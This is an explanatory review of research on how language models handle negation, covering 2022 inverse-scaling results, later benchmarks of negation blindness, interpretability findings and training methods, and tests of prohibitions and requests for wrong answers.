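If newer models improved without necessarily being larger, instruction tuning may be the reason. Truong and colleagues argued for this in 2023. They gave models fill-in-the-blank tests, on which larger models seemed less sensitive to negation, and also pairs of sentences containing negations, asking whether one sentence followed from the other. Making small models bigger had almost no effect on the sentence-pair tests. But text-davinci-003, a version of InstructGPT, beat the model they used as plain GPT-3 on four of five datasets, in one case by 64% to 27%. Telling it that the question required reasoning about negation raised its scores further on those four.

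Truong and colleagues used text-davinci-001 as their plain GPT-3, but Zhang and colleagues list it as already fine-tuned by OpenAI on human-written demonstrations. Text-davinci-003 descended from a different model, code-davinci-002, and had also gone through reinforcement learning. Its lead could come from any of these differences or, as Truong and colleagues pointed out, from similar examples in its undisclosed training data.

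Their other evidence came from Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3. They wrote that it did better than GPT-3 on most of the reasoning tests, but in their own figures it was ahead on only two of the five datasets, even with the extra sentence about negation in its prompt. Its lead was large on one of the two, at 77% to 53%.

Instruction tuning alone was evidently not enough to prevent the decline. The first generation of OpenAI's tuned models scored 61%, 53%, 48% and 31% on the negated questions, from smallest to largest, much the same decline as in plain GPT-3. Jang and colleagues had found a similar pattern for InstructGPT on negated prompts. On the fill-in-the-blank test, text-davinci-003 also made slightly more errors than text-davinci-001. Something in the training of the later models helped a great deal with negated questions, but these comparisons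 cannot isolate what it was. Truong and colleagues cautioned that the failures they reported might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT did well on difficult items from the same tests in a small trial.

### Was it only a lack of ability?

In the online discussion where Perez criticized the PaLM draft, participants also debated what sort of failure NeQA was. One argued that all four first-round winners showed failures of capability. Since most people can do these tasks, this participant reasoned, sufficiently large models should learn to do them, so the tasks revealed nothing about alignment, meaning whether a model uses its abilities as people intend. Someone replied that models of the time surely had a fair grasp of negation already, so the difficulty was probably in getting them to use it. The success of chain-of-thought prompting also supported this view.

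Zhang and colleagues' later figures support different explanations for different models. Plain GPT-3 Davinci did no better than guessing even when the prompt told it how to handle a negation, which suggests that it lacked the ability. That hint alone raised text-davinci-002 from 56% to 88%, which suggests that it already had the ability.

The participant who had called NeQA a capability failure offered to bet at even odds that scale would resolve it within two years, and at about four to one that scale together with ordinary fine-tuning would do so without chain-of-thought prompting. Text-davinci-003's 71% was progress towards the second outcome, but it fell well short of solving the test. The plain version of GPT-4 would have been a good test of the first, but McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4 results for only five of the prize tasks, which did not include NeQA.

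## How models process a negation, and how often they still ignore it

Models much newer than those of 2022 still often give the same answer to a question and its negation. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 105,048 pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?". They drew the questions from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and pictures, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

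For each model, they looked only at questions it had answered correctly in the plain form, and checked whether its answer changed once they added the negation. This removed the advantage that small models had in 2022 from not knowing the answers. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, had also called for separating a model's lack of knowledge from its failure to handle negation. They call it "negation blindness" when a model fails a negated question despite knowing the answer to the plain one.

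| Model | Plain questions answered correctly | Share of those answers that changed under negation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |

In Gemma 3, a family of downloadable Google models, larger models now generally handle negation better, but on one of the reasoning benchmarks the 12-billion-parameter model changed 50% of its answers when the question was negated, while the 4-billion-parameter model changed 66%. The models' scores also cover different questions, because the larger models knew more of the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither is among the strongest of late 2026. Luna answered more plain questions correctly than any Gemma model but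 changed its answer less often than the largest Gemma model, so a model that knows more answers evidently doesn't always handle negation better.

Some of the repeated answers may be more reasonable than they look. "What is not the capital of India?" has thousands of right answers, and a person might well take the "not" for a typo. Yoon and colleagues deliberately kept questions that were grammatical but unnatural, so a model that treats the "not" as a typo and answers "New Delhi" fails their test.

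### Why confidence hurts while size helps

Yoon and colleagues also found that the open models were more likely to keep an answer when the prompt was negated if they had been more confident in it, meaning they had given its tokens a higher probability. This association varied in strength between models. It seems to conflict with the Gemma result, since larger models tend to be more confident.

The two findings are compatible because one compares questions within a model and the other compares models. Suppose that, within each model, negation reduces every answer's lead over its nearest rival by a fixed amount. An answer changes only if its lead is smaller than that amount. A small model might have leads of 2, 4 and 6 on three questions, in arbitrary units. If negation reduces each lead by 3, one answer changes. A larger model might have leads of 3, 5 and 7. If negation reduces each lead by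 6, two answers change. In both models, the answers with the biggest leads stay the same, but the larger model does better because the effect of negation increases more than the leads do.

In 2022, by contrast, models' knowledge had apparently grown faster with size than their response to words such as "incorrect". The newer finding shows the same problem on individual questions. The better a model knows an answer, the less likely a negation is to change it.

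Models also tended to have a usual replacement, an answer they often switched to when a question was negated. If a model's usual replacement is Paris, it can correctly answer what is not the capital of Spain, but the same replacement is wrong when the question is about France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues compared, answers changed less often when the original answer was also the usual replacement.

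### Models respond to "not" without changing their answer

A repeated answer does not mean that the negation had no effect. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, separated the two by comparing accuracy with sensitivity. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as one about an animal that can fly and one about an animal that cannot, and compared the probabilities of two possible next words. Let *a* be the right word for the plain prompt *P*₊ and *b* the right word for the negated prompt *P*₋. A model is accurate on the negated prompt if

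$$\frac{p(b \mid P_-)}{p(a \mid P_-)} > 1$$

but it is sensitive to the negation if

$$\frac{p(b \mid P_-)}{p(a \mid P_-)} > \frac{p(b \mid P_+)}{p(a \mid P_+)}$$

A model that narrows the familiar word's lead without overturning it is therefore sensitive and still wrong.

Six open models got over 91% of the plain prompts right but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Their sensitivity was above 95%, but this measure is lenient because it counts a tiny shift in the right direction as much as a large one. The high sensitivity therefore shows that the models register the negation, but doesn't show that they understand it well.

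With two possible words, an accuracy near 50% could come from guessing. Zhou and colleagues checked this with OLMo-2, a model whose developers released snapshots from different points in its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. A model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50% throughout. The curve resembles the U-shaped scaling on NeQA, except that the amount of training varied instead of the model's size.

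Zhou and colleagues disabled parts of the models to find out what was lowering accuracy. These models process text in a stack of layers, and in each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier words. A feed-forward block then transforms the result. The state at the last word, after the last layer, determines the prediction. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers restricted every attention head to the first token and the current one, so it could not bring in information from the words between them.

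Accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. The late heads had been making the familiar answer more likely again, probably because words such as "fly" and "bird" so often occur together. By the layer where the intervention worked best, the models had nearly reached their full accuracy on plain prompts, so the late heads added little there. But Zhou and colleagues report results from the best layer for each model, which makes the intervention look somewhat more effective, and about a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention is only part of the problem.

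### Suppression and construction

A model could compute "not a gas" in at least two ways. In suppression, it brings up the usual candidates and makes those related to gas less likely. In construction, it forms an internal representation of "not a gas", which makes words such as "solid" more likely. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Zhou and colleagues traced a process with three steps. Early layers carry information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By the fourth layer, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's state at that phrase whether a negation had come before it. Middle layers then combine the negation with the phrase and pass the result to the end of the prompt. When the researchers disabled the attention heads around layer 14 of Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. Later feed-forward blocks turn the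 result into specific words, such as "metal" for something that is not a gas.

To compare the two methods, Zhou and colleagues looked at which words the middle attention layers raised or lowered most. Using another language model as the judge, they found that at least one of the ten most raised words fitted the negated phrase in over 80% of the prompts, while a word related to the original phrase was among the most lowered in over 30%. They concluded that construction plays the larger part. The gap between these figures probably overstates the difference, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which makes a chance match with the negated phrase more likely.

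Yoon and colleagues give a different account, based mainly on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. After "What is not the capital of Spain?", some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads strengthen the general category, so the answer is still a city. Feed-forward neurons then promote a particular city, often the same one whatever the original answer was. When the model ignores the negation, all these steps still happen, but more weakly. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it did not.

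Zhou and colleagues blame a competing process that brings the old answer back, while Yoon and colleagues blame a correction that is too weak. Both can be true, since the outcome depends on whether the competing process or the correction is stronger. The prompts also differ. "Not a gas" has a natural opposite that a model can construct, whereas "not Madrid" leaves every other city and no reason to prefer one.

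Neither account necessarily holds for every model. Yoon and colleagues calculated the average change that a negation makes to a model's internal state and then subtracted it. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share of negated prompts that got the original answer rose from 5% to 42%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the subtraction made almost no difference at the layer they chose.

### Training a stronger correction

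If the correction is too weak, training could amplify it. Yoon and colleagues took a model's scores *z* for the possible next tokens, with and without the negation, and exaggerated the difference:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,(z_{\text{negated}} - z_{\text{plain}}), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

They increased β until another token scored higher than the original answer, by a margin that grew with the model's initial confidence. They then trained the model to match these targets, with a penalty for changing its responses to plain questions.

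Training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on one factual benchmark made it change its answer more often when a question was negated. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on that benchmark and from 47% to 85% on the five benchmarks left out of training. Accuracy on plain questions stayed the same, unlike in the 2022 fine-tuning of small OPT models. This is good evidence that a model can learn to tell plain and negated questions apart.

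Ordinary fine-tuning changed about as many answers as the new method, but largely by teaching the model a few stock replies. When the original answer was also the most common replacement, the model changed it only 19% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, down from 34% before. The new method raised this rate to only 40%, so it reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

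The wording of a negation can matter as much as the choice of model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether someone who must be at a party will probably be there. When they asked whether the conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", the models answered correctly 52.3% of the time. When they used "not correct" or "not valid" instead, accuracy fell to 33.6% overall and from 78% to 21% for Claude Opus 4.7.

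Scores that far below 50% on a yes-or-no test show that the models read the question consistently, and perhaps sensibly. As Hasan and colleagues point out, "Is it not correct that ...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Opus answered "yes" to 10% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 66% of those with "not". Many people would probably answer the same way, so the drop is weak evidence that the models misunderstand "not". How models read "not" also can't explain the 2022 result, because Jang and colleagues used words such as "incorrect".

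A model must also work out how much of a sentence a negation covers. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found signs that this is harder than spotting the negation. They extracted an internal representation of a task from worked examples and inserted it into two small models that were given no examples. The models then identified the negating word in up to 90% of the test sentences, but the words it covered in at most half.

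### Judging an action and obeying a prohibition

Asking for a wrong answer, negating a question and forbidding something are different requests, and a model that fails at one may manage another, but they are easy to confuse. Hasan and colleagues cite *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) for the finding that open models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time, but Elkins and Chun tested moral judgments and say they did not test whether models obey instructions.

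They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and asked whether the model agreed. Disagreeing with the negated proposal counted as endorsing the robbery. By this count, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time with the plain proposal and 77% with the negated one. They endorsed it 100% of the time across dilemmas with a more complicated proposal, such as that a father should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store, but that version differed from the plain proposal in more than the negation.

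An endorsement rate of 77% means that the models agreed with "should not" 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should". This would happen if the models ignored the "not", but also if they tended to disagree with any statement. Hasan and colleagues found that most of their models leaned towards either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question.

People who read 198 of the responses judged that 38% of the supposed endorsements did not endorse the action. In most of these, the model's explanation opposed it. Based on the readers' labels, genuine support across all 16 models was 34% with the plain proposal and 26% with the simple negation. The small models' answers are clearly unreliable, but the study does not show that telling a model "do not" makes it approve of the action.

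A word game is a better test of whether models obey a negation. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using any from a list of forbidden words. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model produced an acceptable description for 91% of the cards when it had seen the list and 34% when it had not. The same model changed only 39% of its answers when Yoon and colleagues negated a question.

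In Taboo, the forbidden words are easier to avoid because there are many ways to describe a thing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) instead forbade the one natural answer, for instance by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". Qwen2.5-7B, the only model tested, used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to say it anyway, and in 44% when the word's original probability was at least 80%. The instruction still had a large effect in the second group, reducing use of the word from at least 80% to 44%. The higher failure rate for more probable words looks much like the confidence effect in negated questions, and the failures again arose in the late layers.

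### Requests for a wrong answer, and the effect of reasoning

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that go against what they usually learn in training. One of its eight categories, which asks for deliberately incorrect answers, is the closest recent counterpart to the 2022 prompts. On the English version, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94% and Claude Opus 4, with reasoning, scored 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 31%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero. Some models can therefore do what Jang and colleagues asked, at least when they write their own answers instead of choosing between options.

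Many of the high scorers write out reasoning before they answer. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons first scored 58% and the version that doesn't scored 22%, although the two also differ in their training. Reasoning helped with the other requests too. In Taboo, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rules for 97% of the cards with reasoning and 72% without. In the moral dilemmas, the largest swing in endorsement between wordings was 47 points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it.

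Several of the worst results come from tests that gave models little chance to reason before answering. Zhou and colleagues compared probabilities for the next word, Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, and Elkins and Chun required models to give a decision before explaining it. These failure rates probably overstate how often a model that reasons first would ignore a negation.

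However, reasoning does not always prevent these failures. Gpt-oss-120b, which also reasons, scored only 33% on requests for incorrect answers. *Inverse IFEval* attributes such failures to fine-tuning on many correct answers and hardly any deliberately wrong ones. A model might then understand the request but still give the right answer because of this training. The plain GPT-3 and OPT models of 2022 had not been fine-tuned this way, so a low score today can have a different cause from a low score then.
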